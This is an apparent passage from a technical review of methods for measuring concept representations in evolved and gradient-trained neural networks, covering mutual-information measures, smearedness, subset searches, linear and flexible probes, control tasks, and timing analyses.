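As a different baseline, Marstaller and colleagues generated 100,000 random networks of each type before evolving any, and recorded their fitness and R. The two types did not differ on either measure, and networks with high fitness were very rare. They then evolved each type in 200 runs of 10,000 generations. Average fitness and average R both rose along the lines of descent. Markov Brains finished higher on both and were the only type to produce perfect networks, 18 in all.

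R and fitness both rose over the generations, but this is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because any two quantities that increase over the generations will appear related. Comparing the 200 finished runs of each type avoids this problem. Among Markov Brains, the rank correlation was 0.55, with a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of arising by chance. Among weighted networks, it was −0.10, with a probability of 0.15, so it is indistinguishable from no correlation. Marstaller and colleagues conclude that R increases with fitness "independently of the system used", which fits the averages over generations but not this comparison.

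They speculate that weighted networks struggle to internalise the state of the world because a weighted sum passed through a squashing function can do little more than a set of AND operations, whereas a gate can compute anything. But a concept list that left out what these networks track would also produce the same flat correlation.

Other evidence also suggests that weighted networks can improve without gaining much R. Marstaller and colleagues report, without showing the data, that R stayed roughly constant while fitness rose in an earlier experiment with fixed wiring. Hintze and colleagues suggest a reason. A recurrent network is built to keep information circulating, so it probably has some from the start and has to evolve a use for it, whereas a Markov Brain must first evolve the ability to carry information. If they are right, recurrent networks acquire R with little evolution, and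 one should not expect it to separate the good ones from the bad.

Marstaller and colleagues also measured how far the latest sensor reading determines the next move, using I(S:A), where S is the sensor reading at one step and A is the state of the motors at the next. In Markov Brains this rose at first and then fell, while in weighted networks it rose slightly overall. The total entropy of the motors stayed fairly constant, so the Markov Brains' moves came to depend less on the latest reading. The researchers infer that internal states were increasingly guiding the agent. They acknowledge that the motors might instead be reacting to older sensor signals, but those signals would also have to pass through internal states, because the sensors store nothing. This supports the claim that memory mattered, but does not show that the memory was of size, side or direction.

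In later work, Kirkpatrick evolved block-catching networks with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search that sorts networks into bins by chosen properties and keeps the best performer in each bin. With R as one of those properties, average performance was highest where R was between 0.8 and 1.0 bits. The three yes-or-no concepts on the list could provide up to 3 bits before subtracting what the sensors show, so these networks performed well while holding much less than the full list.

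The random networks from 2013 show how much R arises in unselected wiring, but not how much of an evolved network's R is coincidence. Evolution might favour networks that pass through more hidden states, which would raise their chance score along with their fitness. Chance is especially likely to inflate the overall R from 2013 because that measure treats all ten hidden units and both motors as one variable with 4,096 possible states. Shuffling the labels by trial for each network on the line of descent, then subtracting the resulting chance score, would show how much of the rise in R remains.

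## Finding which units hold a concept

The R of all ten hidden units together measures how much of a concept a network holds, but not which units hold it. Hintze and colleagues therefore calculate R separately for each concept and each unit, and put the results in a representation matrix with one row per concept and one column per unit. Rⱼᵢ is the entry for concept j and unit i.

Three concepts and ten units give 30 entries. An invented network with only four hidden units might have this matrix, in bits:

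| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Size | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 4 could still matter, because it might hold an unlisted fact or carry out an intermediate step. Hintze and colleagues expected a person designing a block-catcher by hand to give each concept its own unit and use the other units for computation, which would leave most of the matrix empty. The evolved networks followed this pattern less closely.

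### Measuring how smeared the information is

Information is smeared if one unit holds several concepts or one concept is spread over several units. Hintze and colleagues measure each kind of smearing by comparing entries in pairs, counting the smaller entry in each pair as the overlap, and adding up the overlaps.

To measure several concepts in one unit, the comparison runs down each column:

Σᵢ Σ_(j>k) min(Rⱼᵢ, Rₖᵢ)

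The values for unit 1 come from the paper's example. Direction and size overlap by 0.2 bits, direction and side by 0.2, and size and side by 0.3, for a total of 0.7 bits. The other units add nothing to this total because none holds more than one concept.

To measure one concept over several units, the comparison runs along each row:

Σⱼ Σ_(i>k) min(Rⱼᵢ, Rⱼₖ)

In the direction row, unit 1 overlaps with units 2 and 3 by 0.2 bits each, and units 2 and 3 overlap with each other by 0.6 bits, for a total of 1.0 bits. Size and side add no overlap because only unit 1 holds them.

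The paper calls these sums "concept-smearedness" and "node-smearedness", but the names are swapped between its text and its equations, so it is safer to describe each sum in words.

Comparing networks by these sums requires care because neither sum adjusts for the total amount of information. Doubling every entry doubles both. A concept that scores 0.1 bits in each of ten units has 45 pairwise overlaps and a sum of 4.5, while one that scores 1 bit in each of two units has one overlap and a sum of 1. The sums are also the same whether ten units hold the same 0.1 bits or each holds a different 0.1 bits.

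Scores that arise by chance also add up across units. In a log of 2,048 independent rows, a unit unrelated to a concept still scores about 0.003 bits on average, so ten such units can add up to about 0.13 bits per concept. Markov Brains partly avoid this because a unit that no gate writes to never changes and scores exactly 0.

### The 2018 comparison of three network types

Hintze and colleagues evolved each network type in 400 runs of 10,000 generations. They compared the matrices of only the perfect agents (154 Markov Brains, 64 LSTMs and 130 recurrent networks), so differences in skill don't affect the comparison.

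Markov Brains were the least smeared on both sums, followed by LSTMs and then recurrent networks. Along the lines of descent, particular units in Markov Brains came to hold the block's direction early and kept doing so. In recurrent networks, nearly every unit held some of it. In LSTMs, the amount in each unit kept changing over the generations, which Hintze and colleagues attribute to the dense wiring.

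They also tested how well the agents coped with sensor noise. At every step, each sensor had a probability p of receiving a random 0 or 1 instead of the true reading. Half of these replacements match the true reading anyway, so p = 0.2 makes a sensor wrong 10 per cent of the time. They tested each agent 20 times at each noise level. Markov Brains were the most robust and the least smeared, recurrent networks were the least robust and the most smeared, and LSTMs were in between on both measures. Hintze and colleagues fitted a line through the average smearedness and robustness of the three types, and concluded that smeared representations make networks more vulnerable to noise.

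Three averages are very weak evidence that smearedness and robustness are linked. If they were unrelated, the types would fall in opposite orders on the two measures one time in six. The types also differ in many other ways, including whether their units are binary and whether evolution can change their wiring. A Markov Brain can leave a sensor unconnected, and then noise on that sensor does no harm. In the other two types, every sensor feeds into the whole network. Some of the smearing may also come from the concept list, because a unit that holds a single unlisted fact can score for several listed ones.

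It would be more informative to test whether, within one type, the more smeared of the 154 perfect Markov Brains lose more performance under noise. The paper's scatter plot shows individual networks, but the fitted line uses only the three averages. Showing that smearing causes fragility would also require changing the smearing while leaving the rest of the network alone.

### Information held only by groups of units

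A representation matrix can be empty even when the network holds a concept perfectly. Suppose M1 is a random bit, and M2 is on exactly when M1 and the concept E differ (M2 = M1 XOR E). Assume for simplicity that the sensors carry no information about M1, M2 or E.

| E | M1 | M2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Knowing M1 alone or M2 alone leaves E equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each unit holds 0 bits about E. But E is 1 when the two units differ and 0 when they match, so the pair holds 1 bit. Both smearedness sums are 0, as they would be if a single unit held the concept.

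One quick check is to compare the sum of each row of the matrix with the joint R of all the units. If the joint R is clearly larger, even after subtracting the chance score, some group of units holds information that its members do not hold separately. Such a group can also exist when the joint R is not larger, because duplicate copies in other units can inflate the sum and hide the group.

Finding the group takes a search. Ten hidden units form 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty subsets. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, which the journal *Entropy* published in 2022, search them in order of size:

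1. Choose the share of the concept's entropy that a subset must account for. A share of 1 requires perfect prediction.
2. Test all single units, then all pairs, then all groups of three, and so on.
3. Stop at the first size where some subset reaches the required share. This size is the concept's fragmentation.

A successful subset that contains no smaller successful subset is called a distinct informative set. A concept can have several such sets, for example when two separate groups of units each hold a copy of it. Adding units cannot reduce the information, so testing all the units together first shows whether any subset can succeed.

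Bohm and colleagues calculate the mutual information between a subset and a concept without conditioning on the sensors, so their search can miss a unit that is informative only when combined with the current sensor reading. A search based on R would instead use I(E:subset|S) and require it to reach a given share of H(E|S), the uncertainty about E that remains once the sensors are known.

Testing so many subsets also makes false positives more likely. If a network encoded nothing about a concept, about 51 of the 1,023 subsets would still pass a test with a 5 per cent error rate. Repeating the whole search on each set of shuffled labels corrects for this, because the best subset found with the real labels can then be compared with the best subsets of the same size found with shuffled labels.

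### What the subset search found

Bohm and colleagues first used a memory task, in which a network receives one random bit per step and must output the bits from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. Of 250 evolutionary runs, 100 produced Markov Brains that performed the task perfectly. They show the matrices of four, each with eight memory units. In two of these networks, each output can be predicted from a single unit. In another, the bit from eight steps earlier is available only from units 2 and 7 together, and neither unit alone holds any information about it. In the last network, predicting one of the outputs requires three units.

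The network that uses units 2 and 7 stores an old bit indirectly. Unit 7 holds the XOR of the old bit and the bit that followed it, and unit 2 holds the following bit. The network combines the two units by XOR, which cancels the following bit and leaves the old one. For example, if the old bit is 1 and the following bit is 0, unit 7 holds 1 and unit 2 holds 0, so their XOR is 1. Bohm and colleagues call this encryption because a one-time pad hides a message in the same way, by combining it with a random key. The task doesn't require secrecy, and the simplest of the four networks just copies bits from unit to unit.

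They report that such encryption is common in evolved Markov Brains. That casts doubt on part of the 2018 ranking, because encrypted information would make a Markov Brain look less smeared than it is. This effect may be smaller in recurrent networks. *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* (Hintze and Adami, 2022) suggests that encryption plays no role in them, presumably because XOR is difficult for weighted sums. Repeating the 2018 comparison with pairs and larger groups would show how much encryption affected the ranking.

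Bohm and colleagues also used a harder version of the block-catching task. The agent must catch blocks of width 2 and avoid blocks of width 4. It must catch blocks of width 3 if they move right and avoid them if they move left. The concept list includes compounds such as "moving left and to be caught". It also includes blocks of width 1 as a control, which should always score zero because these blocks never appear.

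In the three perfect Markov Brains shown, many concepts cannot be predicted perfectly from the memory units, even from all eight together and even in the last quarter of each trial. The researchers suggest that the agents may store information in their position, or discard it once they have settled on a move. Some of the information may also be recoverable only by combining memory with the current sensor reading, which this analysis leaves out.

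Bohm and colleagues then looked for the smallest sets of units that perfectly predict each unit's next state, and drew an arrow from every member of a set to the unit it predicts. Among perfect networks, those with more arrows lost more performance when mutated. This held within both Markov Brains and recurrent networks, which avoids the main weakness of the 2018 comparison. Complex Markov Brains might lose more performance only because they have more genes that can mutate, but that explanation doesn't apply to the recurrent networks, which all have the same number of weights. However, the number of arrows doesn't measure smearedness, and the damage came from mutations rather than sensor noise.

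### Searching larger networks

Every additional unit doubles the number of subsets, so searching them all is practical only for small networks. In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Hintze and Adami (2023) instead start with all the units and repeatedly remove the one whose loss reduces the information least. For ten units, this takes 54 tests rather than 1,023.

Working downwards lets the search find units that hold a concept only jointly. In the XOR example, removing either M1 or M2 destroys the information, so the search keeps both until only they remain. A search that built up from the best single units could overlook the pair, because each unit alone carries zero information about the concept.

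The shortcut can fail when a network holds copies. Suppose three units hold a concept together and two other units hold it as well. Once the search is down to these five, removing any one of them costs nothing, so which group survives is arbitrary. (Copies cause similar trouble when researchers disable units to see what they do.)

Hintze and Adami tested the method on a network whose layout they knew. They trained ten small networks with two hidden units apiece, each to recognise a different handwritten digit, and joined them into one network with 20 hidden units. The search recovered the units responsible for each digit. They say that in an ordinary network trained on all ten digits at once, every hidden unit typically takes part.

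### Evolved and gradient-trained networks compared

That ordinary network learned by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributes to the error and adjusts all the weights together to reduce it. In the 2018 comparison, Hintze and colleagues evolved every network, including the recurrent ones, in which information was heavily smeared, so evolution does not always keep information tidy. They point out that they did not test gradient-trained networks, so the comparison can't show whether gradient training smears information more than evolution does.

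Hintze and Adami's 2022 experiment used the same recurrent network for evolution and backpropagation, to isolate the effect of the training method. The network has 4 inputs, 16 recurrent units and 8 outputs. It sees a block that is large or small, bright or dark, and on the left or right, and must identify which of the eight combinations it saw. The block appears for two of the four time steps, at one of three times, so there are 24 cases. They evolved the weights of 50 networks and trained another 50 by backpropagation, until all 100 identified every case correctly.

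They then measured transfer entropy, which is what a group of source units tells about a target unit's next state beyond what the target's present state already tells:

TE = I(target next : sources now | target now)

Information transfer per source unit was highest for groups of three in the evolved networks and for groups of two in the backpropagation networks. The transfer also increased more with group size in the evolved networks. Adding noise to the connection weights reduced performance less in the evolved networks. Hintze and Adami conclude that evolution produces more "focused" information transfer.

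Transfer entropy does not identify what the information is about, so it is little help in locating concepts. It also did not identify the important connections, since the transfer did not correlate at any group size with the performance lost when the researchers disturbed the weights.

Another concern is that the 24 cases contain only 72 transitions from one step to the next. If the units are binary and the transitions independent, the usual approximation gives a chance transfer of about 0.06 bits for two sources and 0.14 bits for three. Chance therefore contributes more per unit in larger groups, and it could affect the two kinds of network differently if one kind visits more hidden states. The paper is also inconsistent about the gradient method, naming stochastic gradient descent in the methods and Adam in the discussion.

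Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a much more visible difference. They used networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. One small network generates each image: it receives each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Users saw 15 images at a time and picked the parents of the next generation. The NEAT algorithm mutated the weights and wiring, and gradually added units and connections.

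One of the images is a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network that draws it into layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights and using stochastic gradient descent, to draw a skull that looks identical to the first.

The only inputs are positions in the image, so the researchers could draw each unit's activity as a picture without a concept list. The evolved network contains 24 distinct patterns. Left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to the overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The gradient-trained network is a patchwork of many more patterns, with no clear symmetry before the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas in the gradient-trained network it only distorted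 the image.

Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate mechanisms do what one could do, and "entangled" means that things that should vary independently interfere with each other. This resembles the two kinds of smearing, but a table of single-unit scores could not establish that a network has such a representation, because several units with information about symmetry might be copies of each other or successive steps of one mechanism.

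One objection is that the gradient-trained network could be just as orderly in combinations of units, which pictures of single units would not show. Kumar and colleagues reply that its fine-grained patterns bear little resemblance to a skull. The contrast also remained when they looked at alternative combinations and changed the weights in random directions. The comparison still relies heavily on visual judgement and a few images, although the researchers published all the weight changes, not just the illustrated ones.

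A more serious problem is that the networks differ in more than whether they were evolved or trained by gradient descent. People chose the Picbreeder images without a shared target, and their taste for symmetry may have favoured networks that are easy for people to interpret. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, ran the same evolutionary algorithm with six Picbreeder images as fixed targets. It reproduced the simpler images only with much larger networks than the originals and never reproduced the more complex ones. Kumar and colleagues accept that the open-ended search may matter more than the choice between NEAT and gradient descent. Human taste may not be essential, because in Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, where AI agents chose the images, an evolved skull also changed more smoothly than a gradient-trained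 one.

The block-catching agents evolved towards a fixed score, so in that respect they are more like Woolley and Stanley's networks than like the original skull. The skull therefore gives little reason to expect a block-catcher to have a single dedicated unit for each concept.

Some evidence suggests that a network's internal organisation matters for later learning. Hintze and colleagues speculated in 2018 that smeared representations might make networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, but did not test this. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a related idea with the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built networks by hand that encode the symmetry once, and trained others from scratch on the same function. They then repeatedly retrained both kinds on the right half alone, changing its slope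 and then changing it back. The hand-built networks preserved the left half much better, and Picbreeder networks showed a similar advantage with images. But even a hand-built network could lose its symmetry if the new slope was too different from the old one.

Lehman and Stanley add that a network can be well organised in more than one way. Between −1 and 1, the V is also part of a repeating triangle wave, so one network might encode the V's slope and another the wave's frequency. An experimenter who listed only facts about the slope could mistake the second network for a disorganised one.

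## Using trained classifiers as probes

Counting joint states stops working as networks grow. The LSTMs in the 2018 comparison have 20 recurrent values each. Even if each value is reduced to a 0 or a 1, there are 1,048,576 possible joint states, while each network's log has only 2,048 rows. Finer cuts create even more possible states. Without any cuts, nearly every row may have a unique joint state, and R is then as uninformative as it was for the serial-number network.

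A trained probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the concept from hidden-unit activity, avoids this problem by assuming a simple relation between the two. A linear probe on 20 units has only 21 numbers to estimate, however many joint states there are. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. The researchers froze an image classifier, recorded one layer's activity, and trained a linear probe to distinguish images of snakes from an equal number of other images. They take a successful probe as evidence that the network has learned the concept.

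Trained probes are common in research on networks trained by gradient descent but seem rare in research on evolved ones. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no examples, though some may exist. The evidence on how probes go wrong therefore comes from gradient-trained networks, mostly language models.

### Fitting and testing a probe

For the block's size in the 2013 task, the procedure would be:

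1. Record the raw values of the hidden units, the sensors and the concept at every step of all 80 trials.
2. Divide the trials into five groups of 16, with sizes and directions balanced in each group. Keep all the rows of a trial in the same group.
3. Fit a logistic regression on four of the groups. It estimates the probability that the block is large as 1/(1 + e^−(w·m + b)), where m is the list of hidden-unit values. The fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b that give the correct answers the highest probability.
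4. Score the probe on the fifth group, and repeat until each group has served once as the test.
5. Do the same with the sensors alone, and with the hidden units of unevolved networks.

Whole trials have to stay together, as in shuffling, because the rows of one trial resemble each other. If step 7 of a trial were in the training set and step 8 in the test set, the probe could score well by recognising the trial. When all the test trials are new, the probe should score about 50 per cent on a network whose hidden state only identifies the trial, as a serial number would.

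New trials can still be too similar to the training trials. Suppose an agent stays still and its hidden units don't change until a block comes into view. Blocks of the same size and direction then produce the same sequence of hidden states from most starting positions, only earlier or later. That leaves about four sequences to tell apart, and a probe could learn separately that two of them belong to large blocks. A stricter test is to train the probe on blocks moving right and test it on blocks moving left. A high score would mean that the network encodes size the same way for both directions. If the score were near zero, the network would still be encoding size, but with the code reversed between directions.

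The sensors-only probe is meant to show what the hidden units add, but subtracting its score from the hidden-unit score can mislead. If the hidden units encode only information missing from the sensors, they may score lower than the sensors, making the difference negative. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by training one probe on the baseline and hidden activity together and another on the baseline alone, then taking the difference between their scores. With the sensors as the baseline and scores in bits, this difference is the trained-probe counterpart of R. When they tested the method on ELMo, an older language model, the first layer appeared to hold 0.04 bits more about parts of speech than the second, but the gap fell to 0.02 bits once they conditioned on the word itself.

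A plain logistic regression on sensors and hidden units can still miss information that depends on how its inputs combine, because it only adds up their separate contributions. The latch whose meaning reverses between the left and right outermost sensors has an R of 1 bit for direction, but the regression would give it 0. Fitting a separate regression for each of the eight sensor readings solves this and matches the way R averages over readings, though a rare reading may have too few trials to fit its regression.

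Probing the unevolved networks shows how much a probe can extract without any selection, which can be a lot. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that a linear read-out could recover a simple fact about the input from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Probes can fail on harder facts. Those for the board in the game Othello fail on a randomly initialised network, according to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026).

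An unevolved block-catcher moves differently from an evolved one, so its sensors receive different readings. For a fair comparison, the experimenter can feed the evolved agent's recorded sensor readings into many random networks and probe their hidden units at the same time steps.

### Converting accuracy into bits

If a concept is true half the time and the probe makes both kinds of error equally often, its answers share 1 − h(e) bits with the concept. Here e is the error rate and

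h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

At 90 per cent accuracy this gives 1 − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so the probe has recovered only about half of the information.

| Accuracy | Bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.92 |

Probes with the same accuracy can carry different amounts of information about a concept. Suppose half the blocks are small and half are large. A probe that is always right about small blocks and wrong about one large block in five is 90 per cent accurate, and its answers carry 0.61 bits. If a concept is true in 90 per cent of rows, a probe that always answers "yes" is also 90 per cent accurate, but its answers carry 0 bits.

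The conversion ignores the sensors and the probe's confidence. The experimenter can account for both by using the log loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. Because the block-catcher has only eight sensor readings, the experimenter can compute H(E|S) by counting cases in the recorded data. Subtracting from H(E|S) the log loss of a probe that takes both the sensors and the hidden units as input gives a lower bound on R, apart from sampling error.

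The estimate can fall below zero. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) applied the same idea, without conditioning on a baseline, to five variants of a vision-language model. The estimate was zero for three of them, because the probe's loss was higher than the loss from using each answer's overall frequency as its predicted probability. Log loss becomes very large when a probe is confident and wrong, so a probe can be right more often than chance and still get an estimate of zero.

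### Linear and flexible probes

A linear probe misses an XOR code, in which a pair such as M1 and M2 holds a concept only jointly. Logistic regression fits such a code best with every weight at zero, so it gives the concept a probability of one half in every row and scores 0 bits. A more flexible probe, such as a small network with its own hidden layer, can learn XOR and recover the full bit. Bohm and colleagues found that such codes are common in evolved Markov Brains, so a linear probe is risky for those networks.

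*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is absent. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) give homomorphic encryption as the extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system could use a fact throughout a computation even though no simple probe could find it. They add that computing this way is generally too slow for many practical uses.

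A flexible probe can mislead because it may compute the concept itself. If the hidden units only store the last two sensor readings, for example, the probe could compare them and work out the block's direction, even if nothing in the network makes that comparison. R has the same weakness. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a probe free to use any function measures ordinary mutual information, and they treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the concept.

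For evolved networks, I think a reasonable hypothesis is that the probe should be about as powerful as one step of the network.

In a weighted network, each unit takes a weighted sum of others, so a linear probe finds roughly what one unit could extract from the others at the next step. A gate in a block-catching Markov Brain can compute any function of up to four units, so the equivalent probe is a lookup table on up to four units. R already measures what such a probe would find in small groups.

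### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check how much of a probe's score is due to the probe itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo's activity. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, used wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

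| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest one learned random tags nearly as well as real ones. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not reliably reduce this memorisation.

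Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's probes may be more accurate because the word's identity is easier to read from that layer.

Control tasks still catch mistakes. Without them, the flexible probes for an object's colour in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) would have seemed successful in six language models. In one model, the correct colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82 per cent of the time, but the control probe scored 88 per cent. There were only about eight colours, so ten guesses could cover nearly all of them.

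A low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the representation contributes nothing when the labels are random. If the representation identifies the word, it already contains most of what the control task needs. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports two grammatical properties whose selectivity rose steadily as the model learned but stayed negative throughout training. These properties depend more on context than on the word, which makes them harder to decode than a fixed random label.

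In the block-catching task, the closest counterpart of a word is a trial. But a control that gives each trial its own random label reveals little about memorisation if the test trials are all new, because the probe could not have learned their labels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) similarly argues that control tasks are unnecessary when the training and test words don't overlap and the probe is as simple as possible. Shuffling labels is still useful for measuring chance performance, as long as the labels are moved between whole trials. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences. On a task with two possible answers, the control probes scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real ones were almost perfect.

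An experimenter can also design a control for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives each position in a sequence a fixed random label, so a probe can succeed only by reading the position. For the block-catching task, the control would give each of the 20 time steps a random label. A high score would show that the hidden units encode the time step, which can be mistaken for encoding size when all the steps are pooled.

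Several later methods refine the original idea. One, by Voita and Titov, counts the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe, so a complicated probe has to justify its own length. Conditional probing is another. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a floor, which is what a chosen set of simple inputs already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

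share of headroom = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, then changed the data so that random error within studies dominated. The probe's score, the share of variance it predicted, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the headroom therefore rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the network was still extracting about as much as the data allowed. The conditional probing score roughly halved, which on its own would have suggested a worse network. However, the ceiling is usually an estimate, and if it is too low, it inflates the share.

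For a deterministic block-catcher, the floor for a probe's score is the score achievable from the current sensor reading alone, and the ceiling is the score achievable from all the readings so far. Before the block has come into view, the ceiling for size is barely above the floor, so a low score at that point is not evidence that the network fails to encode size.

None of these methods has fully replaced control tasks, which the overview *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents as a baseline for probes.

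### Simple features take up more of the activity

A concept can be easy to find because it is simple, even if it matters no more than others. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment from the 2024 paper. A network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two facts about them. The easy fact was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The two facts were independent, each had its own output, and the trained network reported both perfectly on new inputs, so they mattered equally for its behaviour.

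The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each fact explained. This is the reverse of probing, since it predicts the activity from the fact. The easy fact explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. The network still encoded and used the hard fact, since shifting the activity along the direction associated with either fact changed the network's answer about that fact alone, unless the shift was extremely large.

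The gap between the two facts arises partly because the network learns the easy one first. Training it on the hard fact beforehand narrowed the gap. The network can also encode a hard fact in more ways, which spreads the fact's variance over different patterns. The gap vanished when the researchers taught the hard fact first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs. The bias toward easy facts isn't universal, since some image networks favoured shape over colour even though colour was easier to learn.

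A linear probe on the whole layer would find both facts, because the network's output layer uses both linearly. The bias matters for methods that look only at the strongest patterns of activity. It could also affect a probe limited to a few units or to small weights, because a weak signal needs large weights. Thresholding values at zero, as in the 2013 experiment, can erase a weak signal. If size shifts a unit's value up or down by 0.8 and the block's direction shifts it by only 0.1, size alone determines the sign.

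All these networks learned by gradient descent, so evolved networks may differ. In a Markov Brain, where every unit is either on or off, a similar bias would have to appear as more units encoding the simple concepts.

### Choosing between R and a probe

The number of trials limits both methods. Even a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 80 trials perfectly if it reads 79 or more continuous units, so only its score on new trials counts.

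| Units tested together | Unit type | Data | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Binary | 80 trials | R, with labels shuffled by trial |
| 4 to 10 | Binary | 80 trials | R if the network visits few joint states, otherwise a probe that can learn XOR |
| 4 to 10 | Binary | Thousands of varied trials | R |
| 1 to 10 | Continuous | 80 trials | Linear probe on the raw values, fitted separately for each common sensor reading |
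| Dozens or more | Either | Fewer trials than units | Linear probe with a strong limit on its weights, and more trials if possible |
| Dozens or more | Either | Many more trials than units | Linear and flexible probes side by side, with the sensors as extra inputs and a shuffled control |

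## Measuring when a concept appears

A representation matrix usually pools every step of every trial for one finished network, which hides when the information arose. Three measures describe this timing. The generation is the point on the line of descent at which a network first encodes a concept. The onset is the first step of a trial at which its hidden units encode it. The lag is the number of steps since the event they carry information about. For example, an ancestor at generation 3,000 might be the first to encode the block's direction, starting at step 6 of a trial and using a sensor reading from step 4, which is a lag of two steps.

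### Lag and the 2013 result

To measure lag, Marstaller and colleagues compare the present hidden state with an earlier state of the world:

R(t−k) = I(E at t−k : M at t | S at t)

When k = 0, this is the ordinary R used above. Marstaller and colleagues calculated it for each generation of both network types and found that R increased from lag 0 to lag 1 and again at lag 2. They also report that it was lower at lag 3, but don't show the data. Their explanation is that a network needs at least two time steps to judge which way the block is moving, and must then decide quickly to reach the right place in time.

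The block's direction can't produce this peak directly. A block that is moving right now was also moving right two steps ago, so the direction column of the log is the same at every lag, and so is its score. The same goes for size. Write F for the two fixed concepts (size and direction) and V for the two changing ones (side and "sensor active"). R then splits into two parts:

R(t−k) = I(F : M at t | S at t) + I(V at t−k : M at t | S at t, F)

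The first part doesn't contain k, so as long as every lag uses the same rows of the log, any difference between lags must come from the changing concepts.

Using the same rows for every lag matters because the first two steps of a trial have no state two steps earlier, so lag 2 can use only 1,440 of the 1,600 rows available at lag 0. Hidden units carry little information about the block at the start of a trial, so leaving out the first two of the 20 steps can by itself raise R by about 11 per cent. Marstaller and colleagues do not say which rows they used.

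The concept "sensor active" causes a bigger problem. It always scores zero at lag 0 because R discounts the current sensor reading. But R does not discount past readings, and the current reading does not determine whether a sensor was on one step earlier. The hidden units have just used that earlier reading, and a unit that merely copies it scores above zero at lag 1. Part of the rise from lag 0 to lag 1 may therefore come from how R is defined.

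An invented network shows how far this can go. The agent never moves. One hidden unit comes on one step after any sensor is on, and a second unit copies the first one step later. The network does nothing else, so it can't play the game. Over steps 4 to 20 of the 80 trials in the 2013 task, the two units together score as follows:

| Concept | Lag 0 | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor active | 0 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
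| Side | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Size | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Direction | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| All four jointly | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 |

(The joint score is not the sum of the others, because the concepts overlap and some information is available only from combinations of them.)

The joint score rises to lag 2 and falls at lag 3, as in 2013. Size and direction together account for 0.28 bits at every lag, and nearly all of the change comes from "sensor active". A chain of two copies is enough to produce the published pattern, so the pattern is not evidence that a network computes the block's direction. The weighted networks also peaked at the same lag as the Markov Brains, which is suspicious because none of the 200 weighted runs solved the task.

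Marstaller and colleagues could still be partly right, because keeping an old reading is one way to judge direction. But in that case the peak measures how long the network keeps its readings, not what it does with them.

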